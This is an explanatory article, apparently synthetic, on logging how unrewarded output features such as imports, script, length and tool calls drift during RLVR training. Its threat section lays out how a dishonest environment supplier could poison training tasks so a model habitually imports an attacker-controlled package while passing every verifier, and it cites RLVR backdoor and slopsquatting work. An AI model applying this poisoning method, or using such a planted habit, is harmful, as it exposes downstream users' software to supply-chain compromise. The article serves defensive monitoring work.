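# Monitoring drift in unrewarded output features during training

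## What are unrewarded output features, and why watch them during training?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program scores each output. The program might compare the final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and reports that the method now underpins most open reasoning models. The score usually measures only correctness. Other features of the output, such as the libraries a program imports, the internet hosts it contacts, and the language, style and length of an answer, don't affect the score. These are unrewarded features, and training can still change them. Monitoring them means recording how often each one occurs during training and investigating unintended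 changes.

### One coding task

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that reads a CSV file of orders and returns the total spent by each customer. The model writes eight separate solutions. Each is a rollout, meaning one complete output or, if the model uses tools, one complete sequence of actions. A verifier then scores each rollout. Here the verifier is a program that runs a few unit tests, which check the function's totals against known answers. A rollout gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

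Training compares the eight with one another. The algorithm most often used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and its baseline is simply the group's own average score. Write $r_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ for the average reward in its group and $s$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rollout's advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

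The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable. If six of the eight pass, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If all eight pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. People who build such tasks therefore try to make them hard but not impossible. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that supply them, and several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

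Of the six solutions that pass, three use Python's built-in csv module, two use pandas, a popular data library, and one imports csvlark, a package invented for this example. All six get an advantage of +0.58. *DeepSeekMath* also assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the line that imports csvlark is reinforced as much as the arithmetic that made the totals correct. The formula doesn't distinguish the code that made a solution pass from the rest of the code in it.

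Over many groups, csvlark's share of rollouts grows if rollouts that import it pass more often than rollouts to the same prompts that don't. If both pass equally often, the pushes up and down cancel on average and only sampling noise remains. The difference between the mean rewards of these two sets of rollouts is the feature's reward uplift. Ignoring complications from length and clipping, which are discussed below, the formula implies that the net push on a feature within a group is proportional to its uplift. For a given uplift, the push is weak while the feature is rare and strongest when about half the rollouts show it, so a rare import that is favored spreads slowly at first and then faster.

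### What the tests leave open

The tests check the totals that the function returns and very little else. A passing solution may use any library installed in the sandbox (the closed-off computer where the code runs), and may contact a remote host if the sandbox allows it. It may loop over the rows or build a dictionary in one expression, comment every line or none, and take 12 lines or 60. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain, "There's probably many solutions that pass the unit tests," and added that some are better engineered than others.

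Programs that pass every test can still differ greatly in properties that people care about, such as security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of code quality and cites BaxBench, a benchmark of back-end programs on which exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. Kadam also ran current models on another benchmark, SusVibes, and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. These figures describe finished models and don't show how the models came to write that way.

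An unrewarded feature is a measurable property of outputs that the designers did not mean any reward term to score. Whether a feature is unrewarded therefore depends on the reward. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained code models on several rewards side by side. One was the share of tests passed, which an unused import does not affect. Another came from a static checker, a program that reads code without running it, and was lower for code with unused imports, poor style or needless complexity. A property that a reward favours by accident still counts as unrewarded, and detecting such accidents is a large part of a monitor's purpose.

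An environment is a package of tasks, tools, a sandbox and a verifier. For example, it might hold a software repository with failing tests, or a copy of a spreadsheet program with reports to fill in. A single training run mixes many environments. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step of training. Drift is a change in the distribution of a feature between a reference model, often the one that training started from, and a later checkpoint, on comparable prompts. The prompts need to be comparable because if the mix of tasks shifts towards data files, csvlark will turn up more often even if the model has not changed.

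### Five reasons a feature can move

A feature may spread because it helps solve the task, because it happens to accompany success, because the optimiser itself favours it, because it carries over from another environment, or because someone planted it.

Help is the most benign of these. If csvlark handled badly formatted files better than the alternatives, solutions that used it would pass more tests, and the model should use it more often. Suppressing such drift would reduce the reward the model could earn. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this for the language in which a model reasons. Under the paper's assumptions, for any limit on how far that language may drift, some looser limit permits a higher expected reward. The theorem does not establish how much reward would be lost under a given limit in practice.

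A feature that only accompanies success looks the same in the reward log as one that causes it. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on environments with no reward term for language, script or length. When rollouts for the same prompt included both scripts, answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average than those in Indic script. Most of the difference came from two environments whose verifiers accept machine-readable fields and English function names. The researchers call this an association, because answers to the same prompt also differ in correctness, length and format, and changing only the script might not have changed the reward. For csvlark, causation can be tested directly by replacing it with the built-in module in the passing solutions and rerunning the unit tests. If the pass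 rate holds, csvlark was not the reason they passed.

The optimiser can change a feature even when the reward does not encourage the change. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this reinforces short correct answers more strongly and penalises long incorrect answers less, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Many people had read growing length as a sign of deeper reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as not very significant in GRPO, where correct and incorrect samples roughly balance, and more pronounced in GSPO, a related algorithm.

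GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to about 72%, while a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes an open dispute over whether clipping gives tokens that are already likely a real advantage. If it does, it should help pandas and hold back a rare package like csvlark.

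The original algorithm had one term that limited this drift, a penalty for moving away from the token probabilities of a reference model. Liu and colleagues drop it. They argue that the penalty kept the model in the region where a learned reward was accurate, and that a rule-based verifier's accuracy doesn't depend on staying in such a region. That is a fair argument about the reward, but dropping the penalty also removes the only term that would have kept unrewarded features near their starting point.

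A habit that training rewards in one environment can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of using goblin metaphors to the reward for a single personality setting, and reports that it spread to answers given without that setting. Similarly, a preference for csvlark learned on data-file tasks could appear when the model writes web servers or scientific scripts.

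### The threat

A record of imports is a security measure because someone may have planted the feature. AI labs buy many of their environments. Barber and Denain describe a market of specialised start-ups, older data vendors and software companies, with contracts that often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so several labs may well train on the same environment. A dishonest supplier, a dishonest employee, or an intruder in the supplier's systems could deliberately alter tasks before delivery, and training material altered in this way is called poison.

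The relevant attacker wants a behaviour that every verifier accepts. Suppose the owner of csvlark also contributes to an environment of data-file tasks, and arranges the tasks so that solutions with csvlark do slightly better. The package reads files properly and the totals are right, so the solutions deserve their passing scores. The owner benefits later, when the trained model habitually uses csvlark in code it writes for customers, because a new release of the package can then contain whatever the owner chooses. This attacker controls the prompts, files and tools of one environment, and perhaps the verifier that ships with it, but has no access to the training algorithm, the other environments or the lab's logs.

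Ordinary quality control checks for a different problem, reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named robustness against reward hacking as their chief criterion for a good environment. One of them said that a high reward must mean the model actually solved the task. The csvlark solutions fully meet that standard.

Parts of the csvlark attack have precedents. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies classical reinforcement learning and robots, in a setting where a simulator supplier can neither see nor alter the rewards but still plants a behaviour activated by a trigger, a chosen pattern in the input. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted harmful behaviour in language models by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the verifier, and the models still scored normally on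 ordinary tasks. Neither attack targets anything as bland as a preference for one library, so the csvlark attack is an inference from them. The inference is plausible because, as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### Why the distribution, and why during training

During the csvlark attack, the lab would see pass rates rise as expected. A reviewer who opened one rollout would find working code that imports a working package, and a malware scanner would find nothing because the package does not yet contain any malware. But csvlark would now appear in one solution in ten, up from one in a thousand. That shift may be the only sign of the attack in the outputs themselves, though a careful audit of the supplier or of who owns csvlark might also expose the scheme.

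Ordinary training has already produced this pattern by accident. Models conventionally put their final answer to a maths problem in a marked box. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares a default verifier, which does not require the box, with a strict one that does. Under a reward term for length, two of three runs of the model Qwen3-4B stopped boxing their answers. Their accuracy was 0.165 and 0.077 by the strict verifier but stayed high by the default one, so a team that followed only the default score would have seen nothing wrong. Training on the strict verifier removed the drift without lowering accuracy. Strict rules are a good remedy for features somebody has thought of, but no one can write one for every package a model might import.

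A single check at the end of training would catch the change in csvlark, say from a 0.1% share to 12%, but it wouldn't show when the rise began over thousands of steps, or in which of dozens of environments. Now suppose the team had logged imports at every checkpoint, separately for each environment. It might find that the share stayed at 0.1% until step 300, that a new batch of data-file tasks joined the mix at step 320, and that the rise began on those tasks and reached the others only around step 500. The team would then know roughly when the rise began and have a possible cause to inspect, though the same pattern would appear if csvlark were simply useful for the new tasks.

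Some of this evidence also disappears if nobody records it at the time. Measuring reward uplift requires rollouts with and without the feature in the same group, and such groups become rare once the feature dominates. Raj and colleagues' script comparison therefore rests mainly on early training, when both scripts still appeared in answers to the same prompt. Their run also discarded every group whose rollouts all earned the same reward, so the effective mix of environments differed from the planned one. They could not reconstruct the effective mix because the surviving logs did not identify the discarded groups.

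Watching during training also helps the team decide which checkpoint to go back to. In the example, the copy saved at step 300 predates the suspect tasks, so the team can resume from it without them. An older copy can be useful even when rerunning training from it is too expensive. In Raj and colleagues' work, a later round of training against a learned judge sharply reduced one branch's ability to extract answers from Indic-language passages. They then trained the damaged model, without any reward, to match the token probabilities of its own earlier checkpoint, and recovered most of the lost score.

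## How do features that no reward names move in ordinary training?

Ordinary training can move an unrewarded feature almost as far as it can go, or leave it nearly unchanged. Raj and colleagues trained a multilingual model whose share of English answers on a test in Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7% within 40 steps. In another team's run on short Python problems, program length barely changed. The arithmetic of the update shows how a modest advantage in reward can produce a large shift like the first.

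### How fast a favoured feature spreads

Consider an idealised model that stores a separate probability $\pi_t(y)$ for every possible rollout $y$ to a prompt. Each training step multiplies that probability by an exponential in the rollout's reward $r(y)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Real training adjusts weights that all rollouts share, so $\eta$ is not the same as the optimiser's learning rate setting.

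Now split the rollouts into those that import csvlark and those that don't. Let $p_t$ be the share that import it and $\Delta_t$ the reward uplift at step $t$. For small $\eta$, adding up the probabilities on each side gives

$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} \approx \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \eta\,\Delta_t .$$

The feature's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at each step by the learning rate times the uplift, however rare or common the feature is.

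Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.5 and that solutions with csvlark pass 10 percentage points more often, so the log-odds rise by 0.05 per step. A share of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, a share of 10% has −2.20 and a share of 50% has 0. Starting from 1%, the package's share reaches 10% after about 48 steps, 50% after about 92 and 90% after about 136. Starting from 0.1% adds only 46 steps, so a rare package still spreads, but later, as long as the model samples it often enough for the reward to affect it.

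This calculation makes the strong assumption that the uplift stays constant. Suppose instead that each rollout in the table either always passes or always fails. Each step then multiplies the probability of every passing rollout by the same factor, so csvlark's share among them never changes, and training only removes the failures. If 60% of csvlark solutions pass and 50% of the others do, a share of 1% ends at 1.2%. For csvlark to reach 50%, its advantage has to last, for instance because training keeps adding new tasks on which the other solutions fail.

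An uplift can also grow. In the early rollouts that Raj and colleagues kept, the reward advantage of Latin script over Indic script rose from 0.062 in the first part of a log file to 0.150 in the middle and 0.165 at the end.

GRPO departs from the idealised update by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify trivial differences. If four of eight rollouts score 1 and four score 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If four score 0.81 and four score 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The update therefore pushes a feature worth 0.01 points in the second group as hard as one that determines whether a rollout passes in the first. Pass-or-fail rewards can't produce such a narrow spread, but graded rewards often do. In a second branch of their work, Raj and colleagues set a minimum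 divisor of 0.05. In an environment with graded scores for instruction following, that minimum applied to 39% of the groups whose rewards varied.

### A model that switched to English

The model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. After supervised training, it wrote in the requested script in 93.5% to 99.1% of tests, a strong habit that later training could weaken. The main branch then went through 40 steps of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt, in four environments. The tasks were maths problems graded on the final answer, requests for data in a prescribed JSON format, office tasks carried out through tool calls, and multiple-choice questions.

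The language shift appeared on XQuAD-Indic, a test outside the training mix. The model reads a passage in an Indian language and answers with a short phrase from it. As answers shifted to English, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 36.5 to 17.2. Grading more leniently for surrounding prose changed the score by at most 0.24 points. On the English version, F1 rose by 11.7 points. The move from 8.7% to 91.7% is 4.75 in log-odds, or an average of 0.12 per step, more than twice the rate in the csvlark example.

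The damage was uneven. Translation from English into Indian languages improved, with the score on a standard overlap measure rising from 14.6 to 36.3, so a team that tracked Indian-language output only through translation would have seen progress.

The 0.168 uplift for Latin script is in the right direction to help explain the switch, and its bootstrap interval, roughly 0.149 to 0.187, excludes zero. By environment, the uplift was 0.26 for JSON output, 0.25 for office tasks, 0.10 for multiple choice, and almost zero for maths. But the estimate counts only answers of at least 20 characters, because a bare number or option letter gives little evidence of language. Without that filter, the uplift drops to 0.066, and the figure for maths turns negative. A second random seed gave 0.115. The measurement also uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO acts on normalised advantages. These are further reasons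 to treat the uplift as only an association. Raj and colleagues suggest rescoring matched translations of the same answer to isolate the effect of script, but have not run that test.

The same 40 steps changed how the model presented its maths. On the MATH benchmark, the share of responses with the final answer in a marked box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The overall score rose by 34.8 points, and the researchers associate 33.1 of those with the increase in boxing. Nobody regraded the answers that the model left unboxed at the start, some of which may have been wrong anyway, so its mathematics may have improved a little or a lot. Boxing declined in the length-penalised runs of *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, so training can also remove the habit.

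Rewarding the feature directly did not reliably control it either. The second branch started from the same supervised checkpoint and added an environment that gave a reward of up to 0.3 for words in the target script. Scores on the Indian-language tasks recovered, but the share of answers in the right script on one instruction-following test fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. An earlier attempt had used only Indian-language data with an Indian-language reward, and the model began answering English prompts in Indic scripts, so the team then made English prompts about a tenth of the mix. Because the second branch changed several things at once, its results can't isolate the effect of the script reward.

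### Answer length

Among unrewarded features, length has the best-known bias built into the algorithm itself. The bias comes from dividing each rollout's loss by its length, which Liu and colleagues criticised. In a group where six of eight rollouts pass, each failure has an advantage of −1.73. A failed rollout of 200 tokens therefore gets a push of about −0.0087 per token, while one of 800 tokens gets only −0.0022. A successful rollout of 200 tokens likewise gets four times the push per token of a successful one of 800, so the net direction of the effect on length depends on the mix of successes and failures.

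A learned judge can also lengthen answers, even when other reward terms favour brevity. After the verifier stage, Raj and colleagues continued training against a model that compared pairs of answers. The reward also included length controls and a bonus for the shortest acceptable answer. On XQuAD-Indic, where a good answer is a short phrase, the median answer grew to 153 characters in one judge-trained run, compared with 14 for the main branch it started from. The researchers suspect that a judge of helpfulness rates elaborated answers above bare quotations, but they did not measure this.

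The drift was uneven. In another judge-trained run, the median length fell from 210 characters at step 40 to 83 at step 50, while the share of answers in Indic script rose from 11.2% to 53.1%. Someone who looked only at the step-50 checkpoint would have missed most of this change.

### Reasoning text

Verifiers usually ignore the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so this text is especially free to change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* measures that freedom with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let $P$ be the distribution of human writing and $\pi$ the model, each giving probabilities to the reasoning and answer together for a prompt $x$. Language drift is then

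$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs only require that it exists. They assume that vocabulary and text length are finite, and that human writing, the training data and the models all give every possible text a nonzero probability. They also assume that, for each prompt, some answers are more likely than others to count as correct. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer counts as correct and 0 otherwise. The definition of a training run is very broad and includes any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls.

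Under these assumptions, drift can grow without limit in RLVR. The proof mixes the starting model with a second model that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. As the second model's share of the mixture grows, reward never falls and drift rises without bound. Drift has a finite ceiling in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. The examples include reasoning, so a model that moved too far from them would fit them worse. The ceiling may still be high, and a particular supervised run may drift more than a particular RLVR run.

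The same construction works for csvlark. If importing it never affects the test results, one can describe a sequence of checkpoints whose reward never falls while the package's share approaches 100%. A rising reward curve is therefore compatible with almost any change in unrewarded features. An optimiser may not take such a path, however, and the researchers cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

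Their further theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the attainable reward, is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses a perfect model that never gives a wrong answer, and because human writing sometimes does, the divergence between them is infinite. A model can therefore drift in this sense just by making fewer mistakes, while still reasoning in plain English. The researchers accept that all the divergence may come from the answers. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. This reply is weaker for problems that people can solve. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

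The researchers compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model with both methods on five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. To estimate drift, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from the fragment, without showing them the question. The harder the reasoning was for these models to follow, the more drift the researchers counted.

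Llama and Gemma produced reasoning that was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training, even when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Untrained Qwen already produced a correct answer in about 61% of cases but often failed to stop after it, and around two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started below 10% and had more to discover. The researchers conclude that language drifts when a model must find new behaviour, but not when training only makes existing behaviour more frequent, which they call sharpening. The evidence for a general rule is weak because they tested only three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one dataset.

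The comparison across seeds is the most relevant to monitoring. When models from the other four seeds did the guessing, they were less accurate for Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR than for the supervised versions. The researchers infer that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. Part of this gap is expected, because the supervised runs all imitated the same written solutions, while the RLVR runs had no common text to copy. Still, the result shows that runs with the same data, reward and starting model can develop different habits. With Qwen, the guesses were more accurate for the RLVR models than for the supervised ones.

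Sharpening may also explain a result that the log-odds formula does not predict. If rewards are random, no feature has an uplift on average, so features should move only by chance. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on a maths benchmark for Qwen2.5-Math-7B under random rewards. The share of its answers that reasoned in code, without running any, rose from 65% to over 90% in training with spurious rewards. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues attributed the random-reward result to clipping, which they argued strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes that explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that Qwen had probably already been trained on the benchmark's problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, they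 found that only accurate rewards helped consistently. This is a serious objection to the accuracy gains, but it doesn't by itself explain the growth of code-style reasoning.

### Code and tool calls

How a model uses its tools is closer to the csvlark case than its choice of language is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models to solve competition maths with a Python interpreter. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, with 0.1 subtracted if all the code in a response failed. No term in the reward counted how often the model wrote code or how many separate blocks it ran.

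Before reinforcement learning, one of the two models was trained on examples that people had edited so that the model computed in Python early and relied on the output. When reinforcement learning began, it used code in 86% of its responses on a test set. That share soon rose above 95%, while the number of code blocks per response fell from 4.4 to about 3.5. The other model was trained on examples with a single general hint to use Python. It also began using code more often, but its code blocks per response rose from 1.9 to about 2.7.

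The gap between the models shrank from 2.5 blocks to 0.8. Perhaps both were approaching a number that suits these problems, though two curves aren't enough to establish that. The penalty for failed code might also have helped push the lower number up, by creating a tiny, unintended incentive to write more blocks. In the second model, about 78% of blocks ran without error. If blocks failed independently, all the code would fail in 22% of responses with one block and in about 1% of those with three, so the expected penalty would drop from 0.022 to 0.001.

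Tool habits can also come from the structure of the environment. The office tasks that Raj and colleagues used alternate between one action and one observation. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, their second branch scored close to zero where the test expected several calls in one message, although it did better on conversations with several turns. Given another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of the 96 cases the researchers examined, so it could still make the calls but had lost the habit of making them together.

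Ordinary GRPO doesn't always produce large changes. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short Python problems in two ways. One run used GRPO alone, and the other reused the rollouts for extra supervised lessons, in which the model picked the better of two programs or repaired a failing one. Both runs updated a single adapter, a small set of added weights that made up about 1% of the model.

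After five iterations, the GRPO run had a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.0024, and its solutions stayed near 180 tokens. The run with extra lessons reached 0.0822, about 34 times as much, despite a stronger penalty on divergence. Its solutions shrank from 185 tokens to 95, and to 86 one iteration later. Its pass rate in training rose over the six iterations, but its pass rate on HumanEval, a separate set of problems, fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. That drop amounts to only a few problems, and the whole comparison used one seed. The run with extra lessons also took more optimiser steps, which may explain some of its additional drift. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the comparison lessons made the solutions shorter because their targets were only a single letter each.

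If the low KL divergence reported for plain GRPO, 0.0024, is a per-token average, as is common, it does not rule out a hundredfold rise in the use of one package. If csvlark went from 0.1% of solutions to 10% and nothing else changed, the KL divergence would be about 0.37 per solution, or 0.0020 per token for a 180-token solution.

Small changes in reward design can also alter the amount of drift. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search a code repository and list the files relevant to a bug report. In one version, they reduced the reward for rollouts that averaged more than four tool calls per turn, and KL divergence reached about 0.31 by step 900. In the next, they adjusted the advantage instead, after the rollouts had been compared, and KL divergence stayed near 0.09. They attribute the difference to adjusting the advantage rather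 than the reward. But the new version also weakened updates from rollouts with fewer than four calls per turn, instead of penalizing those with more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

Changing how the final answer was scored also changed how long the model searched. When a third version stopped scoring the line numbers that accompanied the file list, the model settled at about 2.1 turns of tool use. With the earlier versions, it had climbed back to about 2.6.

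### What a monitor should expect

An alarm triggered whenever a feature's share doubled or moved by 20 percentage points would go off even in clean runs. Speed doesn't separate clean runs from problematic ones either. The imagined spread of csvlark, at 0.05 per step in log-odds, is slower than the measured switch to English, at 0.12.

The direction in which an unrewarded feature will move is only partly predictable. The early uplift for Latin script matched the direction the model later moved, and in the maths models the starting number of code blocks seems to have mattered. But nobody could have predicted from the wording of a reward that boxed answers would spread in one project and disappear in another, so a monitor has to check for both increases and decreases. A previous clean run is a reasonable guide when training mostly sharpens existing habits, but the Llama and Gemma seeds suggest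 that a single clean run can't show the normal range when the model has to discover new ones.

Drift can do harm even when no one intends it. The multilingual model lost more than half its F1 score on XQuAD-Indic although no one had tampered with a task, and its developers would have wanted an alert. The normal range is largely unknown for the features most useful to an attacker. The experiments covered here tracked language, format, length, legibility and tool use, but none reported how often a model imported a particular package, contacted a particular host or recommended a particular source.

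## Which features are worth logging?

Without measurements of how package choices or network contacts move in clean training, a team has to choose its features partly on other grounds. It can judge each feature by how much harm an unnoticed shift would cause, what an attacker would gain by causing one, how easily and exactly a program can extract the feature, and how steady it is in clean training.

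An import such as csvlark scores high on harm and attacker value because it can carry a stranger's code into customers' products, and a parser can detect it in milliseconds. We can only guess how steady it stays during ordinary training. Answer length is a weaker candidate because it changes a lot in ordinary training and is of little use to an attacker, although a program can measure it exactly.

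The case for logging a feature also depends on whether a team can recover it later. A team that keeps the full text of its rollouts can count imports or comments months afterwards. But it can't tell from the text alone which hosts a program contacted, which version of a package the sandbox held, or whether that package existed in the public registry that day. The team has to log those facts while the rollout runs.

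Each feature's share should cover only the cases where the model had a choice. For example, csvlark's share of the solutions that read a CSV file is more informative than its share of all programs, which also changes with the mix of tasks. Csvlark's share will also differ between environments if only one environment's sandbox has it installed, even though the model's preferences are the same.

### Imports and installed packages

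Python's parser turns a program into a syntax tree with a separate node for each import statement. This avoids the comments and strings that a text search for "import" would also match. But the parser needs a complete and valid file. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) had only the changed lines of each pull request (a proposed change to a software project), so they used pattern matching and checked it by hand on 100 changes per language. In training, a monitor can parse the whole file because the sandbox holds it after the model's edits.

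Files that don't parse need their own category because they almost always fail the tests. In the earlier group of eight solutions, six passed, and one of those six imported csvlark. If both failures were syntax errors, csvlark's uplift depends on how the monitor counts them. If it counts both as solutions without csvlark, the uplift is 1 − 5/7, or 0.29. If it leaves them out, the uplift is 0. If a rough text search shows that one of them imported csvlark, and the monitor counts one with csvlark and one without, the uplift is 1/2 − 5/6, or −0.33.

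The next difficulty is that the name in an import statement often differs from that of the package a user installs. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow and found 87 distinct dependencies in the answers. Of these, 54.0% were third-party packages and 41.4% belonged to Python's standard library. The other four (4.6%) were unknown, meaning they were in neither the standard library nor PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The models had invented none of these four names. Three were ordinary aliases, such as cv2 for opencv-python, and the fourth was a module inside a larger package.

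A lookup can also match the wrong package. The module sklearn comes from the package scikit-learn, but PyPI also lists a deprecated package called sklearn. Several models wrote myapp as a placeholder, which matches a test package with the same name. A training team can avoid most of these false matches by checking Python's installation records inside the sandbox, which list the package that supplied each module.

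The log should record the imports the model wrote separately from the modules Python loaded. A program that imports pandas also loads NumPy, even if the model never mentioned NumPy. A program can also build a module's name from pieces of text and load the module without an import statement, in which case it will appear only in the record of loaded modules.

The published figures are limited as baselines. Latendresse and colleagues counted each library once, however often the models used it, so their 54.0% isn't a share of imports or of programs. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) come closer to what a monitor would measure in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. They asked eight models, mostly from 2024, to write three programs for each of 525 Python tasks. The task descriptions did not name the libraries in the reference solutions, but the prompt required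 at least one external library. Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all the tasks, and NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the most used libraries for every model. The reference solutions to 305 tasks did not use NumPy, but models used it in answers to 192 of those tasks.

Real projects have a much longer tail of packages. Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests by coding agents in four language groups. Only 29.5% added an import, but those added 3,988 distinct external packages. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and programming languages, so we can't attribute the contrast to agents alone. Still, a list of 50 packages might cover an environment of short exercises but miss most of the variety in one built from repositories.

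New dependencies in the project's manifest, the file that lists what to install, are worth logging in their own field because they are rare and consequential. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added one. A manifest entry lasts longer than an import in a throwaway script, because everyone who later builds the project installs the package.

A package's age and popularity are easy to log and add useful context. The third-party libraries that Latendresse and colleagues found had a median age of 95 months and a median of 1,140 dependent packages. Twist, Harman and colleagues saw pandas in answers to 58% of tasks but never saw Polars, a newer library with similar functions. A five-month-old package that gains share during training is therefore unusual, though it could gain share because it is useful and available in the sandbox. An old package could now be under someone else's control, so the log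 should also include the release date of the installed version.

Library versions are worth logging in their own right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to solve 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks and state the version of each library. Among the tasks where a model gave versions, 36.7% to 55.7% included at least one release with a publicly catalogued vulnerability. The models converged on the same few risky releases. Because this background rate is so high, the share of vulnerable versions is a weak sign of tampering. The share can also rise without any change in the model when someone discloses a new vulnerability. A monitor should store the exact version and look up vulnerabilities separately. It could then detect a switch between two old releases of a package, which a simple count of vulnerable versions would miss.

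### Package names that do not exist

Models also name packages that nobody has published. Attackers can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models almost 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references in their answers were to packages that did not exist at the time.

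Earlier versions of the same paper had reported 4.6% to 6.1%. For every model, the largest correction came from removing import names of real packages, the same problem as with cv2. Churilov also removed names that no registry would accept and names of real packages that were missing from an outdated list. Together the corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. A team that improved its extraction program in the middle of a run would see a similar drop at a single checkpoint and might mistake it for drift. The log should therefore record the program's version, and the team should keep the text of old rollouts so that it can run new versions on them.

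The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package reference (5.02%) and the lowest per answer (2.15%). It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. If training made a model refuse more often, its rate per answer would fall in the same way, so the log needs a field for refusals too.

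A single overall rate would hide the case that matters most for security, in which an attacker uses poisoned tasks to teach a model one invented name and registers it only after training. During training, the name would look like another harmless mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 1,098 invented references spread over 605 names, an average of fewer than two per name, so a name that kept recurring on unrelated prompts would stand out. Repetition wouldn't prove an attack, though, because all five models invented the same 104 names, with an average of about five references per name in each model. Shared training data and common naming habits could explain the overlap.

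Registry checks also go out of date. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models wrote them, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other suggested names had hosted malware before the registries removed it. So the log should record each name with the date and result of its check, and a team should repeat the check before release.

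In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combine an existence check with a classifier that judges a name and its registry data. The locally run coding models they tested invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases on routine tasks and in 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit them. Csvlark is a real package, so it would pass the existence check on any prompt.

### Hosts, processes and dynamic execution

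A monitor should record network contacts from both the source text and the sandbox log, and note where they differ. The text includes hosts that the program would contact in use but not under test, such as an address in a branch that the tests never reach. The log includes hosts that never appear in the text because a library supplied the address or the program assembled it while running.

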